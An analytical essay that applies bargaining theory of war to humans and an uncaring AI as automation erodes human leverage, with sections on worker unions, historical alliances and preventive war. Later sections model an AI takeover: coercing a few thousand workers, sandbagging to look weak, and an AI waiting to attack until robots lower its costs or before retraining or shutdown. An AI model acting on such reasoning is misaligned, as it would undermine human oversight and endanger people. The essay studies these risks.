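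The union's power had legal limits. The injunction kept essential workers on the job, and the labor minister could have suspended the strike for 30 days. The workers' unity also did not last. A smaller union of consumer electronics workers went to court to block the agreement (Sobhan, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, 2026). By July, the pay gap between chip and device workers was a hundredfold, according to the South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers* (2026). The biggest union had by then reportedly lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority (Fan, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*, 2026).

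The money went to the workers at the bottleneck, and the same could happen on a larger scale. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. That group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about it at all. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI would already have to care about them a good deal at θ = 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose, which seems reasonable when its members can replace one another. Nearly a third of the stages in Globaia's atlas are bottlenecks of this kind, where a few people hold strong leverage.

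Some workers are trying to protect their leverage while they have it. Hyundai's union wants job guarantees against the humanoid robot Atlas and says that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement", according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). If the union succeeds, it will slow the rise of θ at one carmaker. Rivals without such an agreement could still automate, so a rule like this would have to cover whole industries to have much effect on AI's independence.

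### A workforce small enough to buy or coerce

A union of a few thousand people is easier to organize than one of tens of millions, but it is also easier to bribe or frighten. Cotra makes this point in her debate with Lee, where she says that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, a few coerced people or willing defectors could become important to an AI attempting a takeover. Ten thousand workers would be about one in 800,000 people now alive, and the AI would only have to find that many who would work for it out of greed, conviction or fear.

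Cotra also asks how skilled the human workers would have to be. She imagines people wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. In Cotra and Lee's discussion, Lee agrees that an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes people would not put up with it.

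An AI that guides workers through an earpiece weakens their leverage without replacing any of them. A technician can bargain when nobody else knows how to fix a machine, but loses that advantage when anyone who can hear and use their hands can follow spoken instructions to fix it. If this works for difficult repairs, workers could lose much of their leverage while θ is still 0.

The exchange condition therefore overstates human leverage in the late stages of automation. If AI production would stop without a last group of a thousand people, then θ is 0, and by the formula humans as a whole could claim almost everything. But the AI has to satisfy only those thousand, which takes a negligible share of the world's resources. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They could also manipulate or coerce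 some people into building the machines they lacked, perhaps in secret.

Coercion is difficult because a technician who services a chip-making machine under threat can damage it and blame a faulty part. Threatening workers on site also requires guards, and until robots can do that job, the guards are people who might change sides. An AI could threaten its workers remotely, for example with blackmail, but it would still depend on work that it could not easily check. Payment and persuasion look more practical at first, and they leave the workers better off than the alternatives, but they do nothing for anyone else.

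### Withholding output from a far stronger AI

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He considers a superintelligent AI that places no value on human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson asks what might stop it from taking everything, and works through four cases, making the human position worse in each.

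In the first case, a government can punish theft with fines or cuts to the AI's electricity and computing power. The AI trades instead of stealing if the threat is credible, meaning humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it steals too much, people move some of their production to a rival's territory, so it takes a moderate amount and they stay.

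In the third case, a single AI rules people who cannot leave. It can take whatever it likes, but if it takes everything, they stop producing much. Thompson borrows this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure dictator taxes people instead of robbing them. Suppose stealing everything yields 100 the first year and 10 every year after, while a tax yields 40 every year. If the AI values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, the tax is worth 400 and stealing is worth 190. A patient AI therefore taxes, and Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they do not die of old age.

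The last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing only what they need to live, which leaves no zinc to steal. If the AI wants zinc, it has to pay before people produce it. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Say the zinc is worth 60 to the AI once it arrives, and the AI could get 30 by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay in advance as long as the delay reduces the value of the zinc by no more than half.

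Only the first of these cases works without valuable human output, because it depends on people's ability to punish (γ in Mohseni's model). The other three fail when machines can do the work as well as people. If the AI that taxes people could use its own robots in the mines it had seized and earn 50 a year instead of 10, stealing would be worth 550, while the tax would still be worth 400. More patience makes this worse for people, because the robots' extra output continues forever. In the case of payment in advance, the AI would have no reason to pay if its robots could earn it more than 60 elsewhere.

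Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for anything humans own. It would have little reason to steal from humans but might harm them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that humans could bribe it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that wants nothing they have. The more worrying case is a self-sufficient AI that has no use for people's labor but very much wants their land and energy.

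Even while AI needs human output, payment in advance depends on two strong assumptions. First, Thompson treats humanity as one producer, so nobody undercuts the others by accepting a smaller advance, as Mohseni's competing suppliers would. Second, he assumes that AI can seize goods but cannot force people to make them. He discusses enslavement separately, as a variety of the third case, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education insofar as these increased what it could extract. This would give people some protection against pointless cruelty, but very little leverage.

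Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than they seem to. Thompson asks whether an AI would stop short of taking everything, and in most of his cases it does. Mohseni asks whether people would be as well off as before AI. A population that pays heavy taxes to a patient AI would meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's.

### When states and companies stop needing people

Governments and companies would have to organize most large-scale withholding, since they own the power stations and employ the technicians, but they might not do it for ordinary people's benefit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these institutions serve people partly because they rely on them, and that automation could end that reliance without any AI planning a takeover.

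In their account, people influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also by doing the work. An institution that depends on workers has to keep them alive, fairly healthy and at least somewhat cooperative. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Companies make things that people want largely because people earn the money to buy them. If AI does the work, less of the money goes to workers, and strikes lose their force because employers can use AI instead.

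States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public education and wider political rights partly to governments' need for skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and police can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and so can give less attention to its citizens. Oil income reduces a state's dependence on taxes, but automated surveillance and weapons would also reduce its need for obedient police and soldiers.

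*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument assumes institutions today serve people well enough for public feedback to work. Where governments already ignore most citizens, the citizens' labor evidently has not protected them much. Retired people are also a problem for the argument. They do little paid work, yet democracies pay them pensions and politicians court their votes. Political rights can therefore protect people whose labor nobody needs, at least while human officials and police carry out what voters decide.

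*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, agrees with the paper that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labor obsolete. That would happen only late in the process, but people could start losing influence much earlier, because AI can take over office work without any robots. A government might come to rely on AI for most of its revenue and administration while chip factories still needed thousands of technicians. AI would then still depend on human labor, but most people would have little say over whether anyone withheld it.

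## Does a lower cost of conflict break a settlement or only change its terms?

Peace between humans and an AI can survive a loss of human leverage. In the bargaining model of war, a fall in the AI's cost of conflict, c_A, can make the AI unwilling to keep terms it used to accept. But both sides still prefer some other terms, worse for humans than the old ones, to fighting. They go to war only if something stops them from agreeing on such terms.

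### The bargaining range as c_A falls

In the earlier example, where w is 0.8, c_H is 0.15 and c_A is 0.5, the bargaining range runs from 0.30 to 0.95. If robots then take over most of the work and c_A falls to 0.05, war is worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 to the AI. The range shrinks to 0.75–0.95, and humans lose the part of it that was best for them. The upper end stays at 0.95 because it depends only on the AI's chance of winning and the humans' own losses.

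An equal split stays within the bargaining range only while the AI's cost of conflict, c_A, is at least 0.30. Below that, the AI would get more by fighting than by accepting half, so its threat to fight is credible. Humans would do better to offer it a larger share than to refuse, since they could still keep up to 0.25, while war would leave them with an expected 0.05. Automation therefore first creates pressure to renegotiate.

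| Cost of conflict for the AI, c_A | Range for the AI's share | Most that humans can keep | Human share if the sides split the gains from peace equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30–0.95 | 0.70 | 0.375 |
| 0.30 | 0.50–0.95 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| 0.05 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

The range still exists when c_A is 0, because humans still lose by fighting and would accept worse terms to avoid it. How much they lose as c_A falls depends on how much bargaining power they had. If they had been getting the best terms available, their share falls from 0.70 to 0.25. If the AI had all the bargaining power, their share stays at 0.05.

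Humans can keep at most 1 − w + c_A, and only c_A depends on the AI's need for people. In the example, 0.20 of the human share comes from the chance that the AI would lose a war, and anything above that comes from c_A. Baliga and Sjöström argue that, in general, if both sides know the odds, each prefers a division proportional to strength over war, whatever fighting would cost. A settlement that gave the AI 0.80 from the start would survive any fall in c_A, as long as w stayed the same.

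### Terms that neither side can change

Escrow and legal rights are meant to make the terms of a settlement hard to change. But suppose humans and the AI have locked in an equal split, and the AI's cost of conflict, c_A, then falls to 0.05. The AI can keep 0.50 or fight for an expected 0.75, so it fights. Both would have done better under a revised split of, say, 0.85 for the AI and 0.15 for humans.

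*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) cites a model by the political scientist Robert Powell in which both sides must consent to any change in the terms. In that model, war is most likely when power has shifted and no longer matches the division of benefits.

Politics can also make terms rigid. In his earlier article, Fearon observes that European princes often bought, sold and partitioned land, but nationalism has made such trades much harder for modern governments. Voters might be at least as reluctant to give up wealth to an AI just because it had come to need them less. The AI's dependence might also fall faster than a legislature could agree on new terms.

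Locked-in terms are safest if the AI would still accept them once it no longer needed people. In the example, that means a human share of 0.20 or less. Humans would find it hard to agree to so little while c_A was still 0.5 and they could hold out for as much as 0.70.

### Things that neither side can divide

Whether people can switch an AI off is close to a yes-or-no question, so a dispute over it may have only a few possible outcomes. Suppose the AI can get nothing, half or everything. When the AI's cost of conflict, c_A, is 0.5, half is inside the bargaining range and the two sides can agree on it. The range narrows as c_A falls, and once c_A is below 0.30, half is too little for the AI and everything is too much for humans, so they fight.

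The usual remedy is to add something else the sides can divide. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. Humans who wanted to keep an off switch could compensate the AI with computing time. Fearon also suggests taking turns or drawing lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts.

A lottery that gave the AI everything with a probability of 0.85 would be worth more than war to both sides before the draw. But the loser would have nothing and would then do better by fighting, since war is worth 0.75 to the AI and 0.05 to humans. Baliga and Sjöström credit Powell with the objection that it may be impossible to bind the loser to the result. Regular payments are more promising because neither side ever has to accept losing everything.

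Side payments should make true indivisibility rare, but people can still treat a divisible thing as indivisible. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon doubts that anyone thought of having the two candidates alternate. Alternating would have broken too many conventions to work. Sharing a government with an AI might meet the same resistance, even if someone could draft a workable scheme.

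### A minimum share for humans

In the basic model humans accept any share, however small, if war would be worse. But people need a certain amount of food, land and energy to live. Call the smallest share that provides these m. The AI will leave humans at most 1 − w + c_A, so peace requires this to be at least m:

c_A ≥ w + m − 1

If m is 0.10 and w is 0.8, the right-hand side is negative and the condition always holds. An AI with a 0.98 chance of winning is more dangerous, because the condition then holds only if c_A is at least 0.08. If c_A is only 0.05, war is worth 0.93 to the AI, so it will not settle for the 0.90 left after meeting people's needs. It might offer humans 0.07, and those who could not live on that would have little to lose by fighting, even with a 2% chance of winning.

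This kind of breakdown is therefore a danger only when the AI is nearly certain to win. At w = 1 the condition becomes c_A ≥ m. The exchange condition has much the same form, but it replaces the share humans need to survive with the share that would leave them as well off as before AI, which is probably larger.

Economic growth could help a settlement last. If AI made the economy so large that people could live on 1% of its resources, then m would be 0.01, and an AI with a 0.98 chance of winning would leave them enough even at c_A = 0. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* replies that growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy humans but gives an uncaring AI no reason to satisfy them. This is right if the AI is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting. But if it has a 2% chance of losing everything, it has a reason to give up 1% of resources for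 peace.

The timing may be less favorable, because people need land and energy on Earth, and the supply of these may grow slowly at first. If c_A fell before the economy had grown much, m could still be large at that point.

### Disagreement about who would win

Nobody knows the true value of w, and the two sides may estimate it differently. The AI will demand at least its estimate minus c_A, and humans will concede at most their estimate plus c_H. If the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' by more than c_A + c_H, no division satisfies both. In the example, c_A + c_H shrinks from 0.65 to 0.20 as c_A falls.

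Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and humans put it at 0.6. When c_A is 0.5, the AI will accept 0.40 and humans will concede up to 0.75, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. When c_A is 0.05, the AI wants at least 0.85, which is more than humans will concede, so there is no deal. Dependence on human labor makes a deal possible even when the two sides misjudge the odds, and this protection weakens as dependence falls. Of the four ways peace could fail, this seems the most likely, because it requires only an ordinary error of judgment.

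Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement must come from something only one side knows. Sharing that information may not settle the disagreement, because each side has a reason to mislead the other. Goldstein expects this problem to be worse than usual between humans and AIs, because a war between them would have no precedent and would involve new kinds of weapons, and because the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He recommends measuring AI capabilities better and building AI systems that analyze information more as people do.

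An AI that wants a larger share has a reason to exaggerate its strength. But if humans would halt any AI they knew to be very capable, a capable AI does better to look weak, and humans would then underestimate w and offer too little. Mohseni shows that even an aligned AI can do better to look weak in this situation.

No negotiating procedure can remove this danger completely. A strong party needs better terms than a weak one to accept peace, which tempts weak parties to claim that they are strong. According to Baliga and Sjöström, a bargaining procedure can discourage such bluffs only if anyone who claims to be strong, truthfully or not, runs some risk of war.

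It is less dangerous for humans to be wrong about how much the AI still needs them. If both sides know that w is 0.8, humans can offer the AI 0.8 and have peace at any value of c_A. They might be tempted to offer 0.35 instead, hoping that c_A was still 0.5. They would keep a much larger share if they were right, but the offer would lead to war if c_A had already fallen below 0.45.

### A run of concessions

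The example so far involves a single bargain, but automation would take years, and what humans gave up one year could make the AI stronger the next. Fearon shows that a side losing power in this way does not always have reason to fight before it gets weaker. In his 1996 model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and the more a state holds, the better its chance of winning a war in the next round. Each round, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or fights. Neither can promise to limit its future demands. Even so, they never fight if the territory is perfectly divisible, neither state likes gambling, and small changes in territory cause only small changes in the odds of winning.

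A concession leaves the weaker side with less and makes it more vulnerable later, but it also gives that side another period of peace and avoids the cost of war. If the demand is small enough, accepting it is at least as good for the weaker side as fighting, so the stronger side does best by demanding the most that the weaker side will accept. The next round is the same, except that the weaker side has less to defend. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a term from the economist Thomas Schelling.

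Suppose each side's chance of winning equals the share it already holds, and the stronger side makes all the offers. The stronger side then takes a slice of c_H(1 − δ) each period, where c_H is the humans' cost of conflict as a fraction of everything at stake and δ is the value each side puts on the next period relative to the present one. If an AI holds 0.80, c_H is 0.15 and δ is 0.9, the AI takes another 0.015 each period, and humans have nothing left after 14 periods. If both sides are more patient, with a δ of 0.99, the slices are a tenth as large, but humans still lose everything after 134 periods.

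The process can also stop by itself. The division settles near the middle from almost any starting point if extra territory adds little to a state's chance of winning, but if it adds a lot, the state that starts out weaker eventually loses everything or nearly everything. The effect of a human concession therefore depends on whether it makes the AI stronger. Chip factories and robots would, while computing time that the AI could use only to search for prime numbers would not. When the thing in dispute has no effect on power, Fearon's stronger side makes one larger demand and then stops. In the example, the AI would immediately demand 0.95 and leave humans 0.05 permanently. Humans would be worse off than under the gradual version for the first nine periods and better off from the eleventh.

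Unlike in this model, automation may improve the AI's position even if nobody concedes anything to it, because companies will build robots for profit. If only c_A falls, humans still have no reason to attack, because war is worth the same 0.05 to them as before and any bargain gives them at least that. If w is also going to rise, war will be worth less to them later, which may make preventive action attractive. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind both preventive war and disputes over things that shift future power.

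A sudden jump in power can also end a series of concessions. Fearon gives the example of strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where giving up a little land can greatly reduce a state's chance of defending the rest. Both sides would be better off if the stronger one could commit to not exploiting the gain, but it cannot, so the weaker one may fight rather than give up anything. Automating AI's supply chain could involve a similar jump. Replacing the last group of indispensable technicians might raise θ from 0 to far above it in one step, and people who had accepted many larger changes might reasonably refuse that one.

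A peace that gradually drains one side counts as a settlement under the definition used here, because at every stage the two sides divide resources and do not fight, though whether it should count is debatable. It is also voluntary in the narrow sense that Fearon's weaker state, near the end, gives up its sovereignty because it would almost certainly lose a war.

It seems more accurate to call such a peace a series of settlements, none of them stable. Someone who cared only about avoiding war would consider the series a success, but most people also want to keep some share for themselves. The human share also couldn't shrink smoothly to zero if people need a minimum share, m, to live. A human population whose share fell below m would have to fight or starve, whereas the citizens of a state that loses its sovereignty usually survive.

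### The alliances around the Great Lakes

The alliances between Native nations and European powers around the Great Lakes are a useful historical comparison, with the Native nations in the position of humans and the European empires in that of the AI. The Europeans needed the Native nations' furs and military help, but later needed both much less.

In *The Middle Ground*, White (1991) argues that the world the two sides built in the region between 1650 and 1815 arose because power was roughly balanced, each side needed what the other had, and neither could force the other to do what it wanted. The French governor gave presents and settled quarrels among his allies. French officials often resented the expense and trouble, but they could not manage without the alliance.

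British victories over France in 1760–61 removed one reason for giving presents to the western nations. General Jeffrey Amherst, the British commander, stopped the presents to save money and expected a shortage of supplies and ammunition to keep those nations quiet, according to the Government of Canada's *In Defence of their Homelands*. In May 1763, an alliance under the Ottawa chief Pontiac went to war. It captured almost every British fort in the area except Detroit, and warriors killed up to 2,000 settlers. Britain restored the presents and issued a proclamation that forbade settlers to enter a designated Native territory. At Niagara in 1764, British representative William Johnson promised 24 nations that the presents would continue every year, according to Shanahan's *The Great Gathering* (2021).

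Amherst had misjudged the cost of conflict. Britain no longer had to compete with France for allies, but the Native nations could still do it a great deal of damage. Once the war had made this clear, Britain went back to something like the old terms.

The need for Native military help rose and fell several times after that. Britain and the American rebels competed for Native allies during the Revolutionary War, but the peace treaty of 1783 did not mention them and gave their lands to the United States. A confederacy of Native nations killed 647 American soldiers at the Wabash River in 1791. After the Americans defeated the confederacy at Fallen Timbers in 1794, British commanders refused to help it, and most of its members gave up the Ohio valley the next year. In 1812 Britain needed allies again, and Native warriors helped it capture Detroit.

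At the Ghent peace negotiations in 1814, Britain first demanded a permanent Native territory between Canada and the United States, then dropped the demand when the Americans objected. The treaty still promised to restore the rights and possessions that Native nations had held in 1811. Neither power found it advantageous to keep that promise, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Aboriginal Title and the War of 1812*.

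Britain's economic and military need for the Native nations then declined. Kiel's *Re-drawing the Line* describes a shift in British economic interests from furs, which came largely from Native suppliers, to grain and raw materials. Peace with the United States reduced Britain's need for Native warriors. It also ended the nations' ability to play one empire off against another, which the National Park Service's *Erosion of the Middle Ground* treats as the turning point.

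The British alliance did not end at once. Britain gave generous presents just after the war, and its agents kept much of their influence for nearly a decade. Darcy writes in *The Red and Black Series* that in 1830 Britain transferred responsibility for relations with Native nations from military to civilian authorities. Around the same time, British officials decided to replace some presents with farm tools and to keep costs from rising, according to a history published by the Government of Canada (1983). Shanahan notes that officials were still distributing presents at Manitoulin Island in 1836, 22 years after the Treaty of Ghent.

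This sequence fits the model fairly well. The war of 1763 came from a misjudgment. After 1815, the terms in British territory got worse step by step, and colonial governments acquired Native land by treaty and legislation without another major war. South of the border, the Americans fought the nations for their land and later moved many of them to what is now Oklahoma. The need for allies declined in both countries, so it cannot by itself explain why the American path was so much more violent.

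Gilles Havard argues that the French dominated the region and used mediation to manipulate their allies, which would mean the alliance was never much of a bargain between near-equals. White replies that the forms of mediation were largely Native and limited French power as well as extending it. Travers (2015) accepts that Britain no longer needed its allies after 1812, but finds that this does not fully explain why settlers refused to treat the Anishinaabe as partners in a province both had helped establish. She also points to local politics, land and economics.

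The biggest problem with the comparison is that the balance of power changed along with the need for help. The settler population of Upper Canada, now southern Ontario, grew from about 10,000 in 1791 to nearly 1.4 million in 1861–62, according to *Treaty Primer Disrupting the Covenant Chain*. The 1871 census counted only about 15,000 Anishinaabe and Haudenosaunee people in Ontario. In the model's terms, w rose while c_A fell, and we can't separate their effects in this history. Land concessions probably sped up the shift, because they brought in farmers who then wanted more land.

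Humans are also in a different position from the Native nations. Native nations gained much of their leverage from rivalry between empires, and humans would have a similar advantage only if there were several AIs that did not cooperate with each other. But humans have some control over how fast c_A falls, because they still own the factories that would build the robots, whereas the nations could not control how many people crossed the Atlantic.

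## What do humans and the AI do when both see the change coming?

Both sides can see automation coming because companies announce robot orders and factories take years to build. An AI that reads the news could estimate when it will stop needing technicians. Humans have to decide whether to act before the AI stops depending on them, and the AI has to decide whether to wait until then.

### Why humans might not believe a promise

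An AI that expects to become stronger could promise to keep today's terms. Humans might not believe it, even if they knew exactly what it wanted, because a stronger AI could get better terms and would have no reason not to ask for them. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can lead the side that is losing power to start a preventive war now, because its position will be worse later.

In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. An Iraq that controlled much more of the world's oil could have driven a much harder bargain, though nobody thought it would go on to invade the United States.

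Humans would have a commitment problem of their own. They could not credibly threaten to fight if the AI later demanded more, because the AI would know that they would do better to give in once the demand came. If they could bind themselves to fight, the AI would gain nothing from its new strength, and humans would have no need to act early.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of war. Each side can secure a certain payoff by fighting. Because war is destructive, these two payoffs add up to less than what the sides could divide in peace, and the difference is the surplus from peace. If the rising side's payoff from fighting is about to grow by more than that surplus, no promise it can credibly make will satisfy the other side. The condition depends on how large the shift is in a single step, so a slow change may be harmless where a sudden one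 of the same total size is not.

### When would humans fight early?

Suppose humans and an AI divide resources worth 1 in every period, forever, and each values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. A war settles the division permanently. Costs of conflict are per period, so if c_H is 0.1, humans lose a tenth of the total in every period from the war onwards. The AI's chance of winning is w1 now and w2 from the next period onwards, when its cost of conflict will be c_A2.

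Fighting now gives humans an expected 1 − w1 − c_H per period, which is worth (1 − w1 − c_H)/(1 − δ) in all. The best peace they could hope for gives them everything in the first period. After that, the AI can get w2 − c_A2 per period by fighting, so it will leave them at most 1 − w2 + c_A2, or everything if that comes to more than 1. Humans prefer this best peace to fighting now if:

1 + δ · min(1, 1 − w2 + c_A2)/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − w1 − c_H)/(1 − δ)

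If δ is 0.9, w1 is 0.2 and c_H is 0.1, fighting now is worth 7. The table shows what the best peace is worth after different changes.

| AI's chance of winning, w2 | AI's cost of conflict, c_A2 | Most that humans can keep per period | Value of the best peace | Better than fighting now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 8.2 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 7.3 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 6.85 | No |
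| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 3.25 | No |

If only c_A falls, the best peace is better for humans than war whatever the numbers, even when c_A reaches zero. As long as w stays the same, humans can keep at least 1 − w in every period of peace, while a war would give them 1 − w − c_H. In this model, automation therefore justifies a preventive war only if it also improves the AI's odds of winning by enough.

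The model treats the labor part of c_A and the AI's chance of winning as separate quantities, but machines that reduce the first would probably also increase the second. A robot that can repair a server can probably also help guard it, and an AI whose power stations run without staff is harder to defeat by withdrawing workers.

In the second row of the table, an AI that still needs people can become much stronger without giving them a reason to attack. But this holds only if humans get at least 0.67 per period in later bargains, when the possible terms range from 0.10 to 0.70. In Fearon's own version, the rising side makes all the offers, so it gives its opponent only what war would. The AI's costs then no longer affect the calculation, and in the example humans would fight if w2 were going to be above about 0.23. A fall in c_A alone still gives them no reason to fight.

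The derivation also assumes that both sides know the odds, that each acts as a unit, and that humans cannot stop the change except by fighting. Its most important assumption may be that the change comes in one step. Suppose instead that the AI's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in equal steps, with c_A at 0.05 throughout. Working back from the last period shows that the best peace beats an immediate war if the rise takes nine periods but not if it takes eight. With δ at 0.9, a period is roughly a year for someone who discounts the future by 10% a year.

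Humans might choose to fight even if the odds stay the same, because keeping the peace can also take a lot of resources. Powell points out that a state may have to spend on deterrence indefinitely. Similarly, as c_A falls, humans could have to spend more on guarding against an AI that no longer has much to lose. In the first row of the table, fighting becomes the better choice if that spending takes more than 12% of all resources in every period. This seems like a lot, though nobody knows how much guarding against a very capable AI would take.

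### How fast could the odds shift?

Goldstein expects power to shift unusually fast between humans and AIs, for three reasons. AI models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, so developers have a reason to keep spending. Some abilities have appeared suddenly in larger models, with almost no sign of them in smaller ones. And AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which could make each improvement arrive sooner than the last.

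A sudden shift in power raises the risk of war because the declining side has less time to find allies, build up its own strength or negotiate. Goldstein cites several examples, including Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 and Iraq's nuclear program, which Israel bombed in 1981. He also thinks some disputes with an AI would be hard to settle because they are about power itself. For example, letting an AI improve itself a little would shift some power to it, while an AI that accepted an off switch would be agreeing to become weaker.

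His evidence is mostly about software. A jump in test scores is not the same as a jump in the chance of winning a war, as Goldstein's own doubts about benchmarks suggest. Because software can improve much faster than anyone can build robots, a sudden rise in w might come while c_A is still high, as in the second row of the table. The AI's need for human labor would then absorb some of the shock. If the same rise came ten years later, after robots had taken over most of the work, the result could be closer to the last row.

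Humans might not start a preventive war even if it were in their interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that states would start one over a rival's AI program. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, destroying the program may not be feasible, and it is hard to imagine attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. The first two reasons also apply to a conflict with an AI, since people may not believe in the threat and an AI that runs in many places would be hard to destroy. The third applies only in part, because people could switch off data centers in their own country without provoking a nuclear power.

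Uncertainty should also discourage humans from fighting. If they don't know whether they face the first or last row of the table, they do better by fighting only when they put the chance of the last row above about 24%. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI, likewise argues that reassurance works best on rivals who are unsure what to expect. It could keep them from becoming worried enough to attack.

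Better measurement of AI capabilities helps to prevent wars that start because one side misjudges the odds, but it could cause a preventive war by confirming that power is shifting. Powell sees something like this in the 1930s. Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede, and it went to war.

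### Halting automation instead of fighting

Instead of going to war to prevent the change, humans could stop building the robots. Mohseni models this option in two periods in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. The two sides make a bargain in the first period, and humans can then halt the transition and keep the bargain's terms. If they don't, they must bargain again with an AI that is more capable and less dependent on them.

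Humans halt whenever the new bargain would give them less than the old one. If they would halt at one level of independence, θ, they would also halt at any higher level, other things being equal. Rising independence alone can therefore justify a halt, whereas a fall in c_A alone never justified a war in the two-stage model. This is because a halt in Mohseni's model lets humans keep everything they would risk in a war.

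In the example from the one-period model, where w is 0.8 and c_H is 0.15, war is worth 0.05 to humans. If the sides split the gains from peace equally, the human share is 0.375 when c_A is 0.5, but only 0.15 when c_A has fallen to 0.05. Humans would not start a war worth 0.05 to avoid ending up with 0.15. But they would want to freeze automation and keep 0.375 if they could, unless automation was going to make the economy more than 2.5 times as large, in which case the smaller share would be worth more.

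They would also have to act before c_A falls below 0.175. Below that level, war is worth more to the AI than the 0.625 it holds under the old terms, so it would rather fight than accept a freeze. Halting is easiest early on, but most people have little reason to want it then.

Mohseni finds that many halts would be wasteful, meaning that both sides would have done better by continuing on terms the AI could not credibly promise. In one example, resources in human hands become more than three times as productive after the transition, and the AI becomes fifty times as capable. Wasteful halts occur in 65% of the cases he tried if the AI cares nothing for humans. Surprisingly, the figure rises to 86% if the AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.8 and its own goal a weight of 0.2. A more caring AI offers better terms at first, so humans then have more to lose and more reason to halt. The figure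 falls to zero only when the weight on human welfare is above about 0.995. These percentages depend on the cases he chose.

The weakest assumption is that humans can halt at all. Companies expect to profit from robots, and a country that stopped alone would fall behind the others. A halt also protects the old terms only while it lasts, so a ten-year halt would delay the shift in power without preventing it.

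### Why an AI might wait

The AI faces the same kind of choice as the humans. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that humans may switch off in any period and that can remove this risk by taking over. The takeover always succeeds but has a one-off cost. If the chance of a shutdown is 1% per period and the AI values income in the next period at 0.99 times income now, obeying is worth about 50 periods' income. Taking over is worth 99 periods' income minus the cost, so it is the better option for the AI if the cost is below about 49.

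Nothing in this model changes over time, so an AI that would ever take over does it immediately. If the AI expects robots to make a takeover less costly soon, it has a reason to leave people alone for now, even though the robots will make it more dangerous later. Suppose a takeover would cost 40 periods' income today and 10 in the next period. Acting now is worth 59 periods' income, while waiting one period is worth about 88, even with the risk of a shutdown.

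Saklakov also concludes that no stable peace is possible if an AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover. Either the AI attacks, or humans see the danger and shut it down first. In the bargaining model, some deal is still possible when c_A is zero. Saklakov's model rules this out because the AI can only obey or take over, and nobody can offer it a larger share.

In the one-period example, a war was worth 0.30 to the AI when c_A was 0.5 and 0.75 when c_A was 0.05. If c_A falls that far in one period and δ is 0.9, waiting to fight is worth 0.675 multiplied by the chance that the AI can still act. The AI should therefore wait unless it thinks the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime is more than about 56%. This ignores anything the AI would gain under the settlement while it waited, which would make waiting more attractive.

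In reality the change would be more gradual. Suppose the value of war to the AI rises from 0.30 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, and the AI is patient, with a δ of 0.99. If it has a 1% risk per period of losing its chance to attack, it waits until the end. If the risk is 10%, it attacks when the value reaches 0.45, a third of the way through the rise. Making an AI's position less secure may therefore lead it to attack earlier. That could help humans, because an earlier war would harm the AI more and it might be less likely to win, but humans would also have less time to prepare.

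*Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes three risks an AI would face by delaying a takeover attempt. Further training might change its goal by accident, developers might correct the goal on purpose, or they might replace the model with a better one. The post suggests that an AI would weigh how fast its goal was likely to drift against how fast its odds of success were improving. If waiting looked too risky, the first takeover attempt might come from a system that was still worse than people at many tasks.

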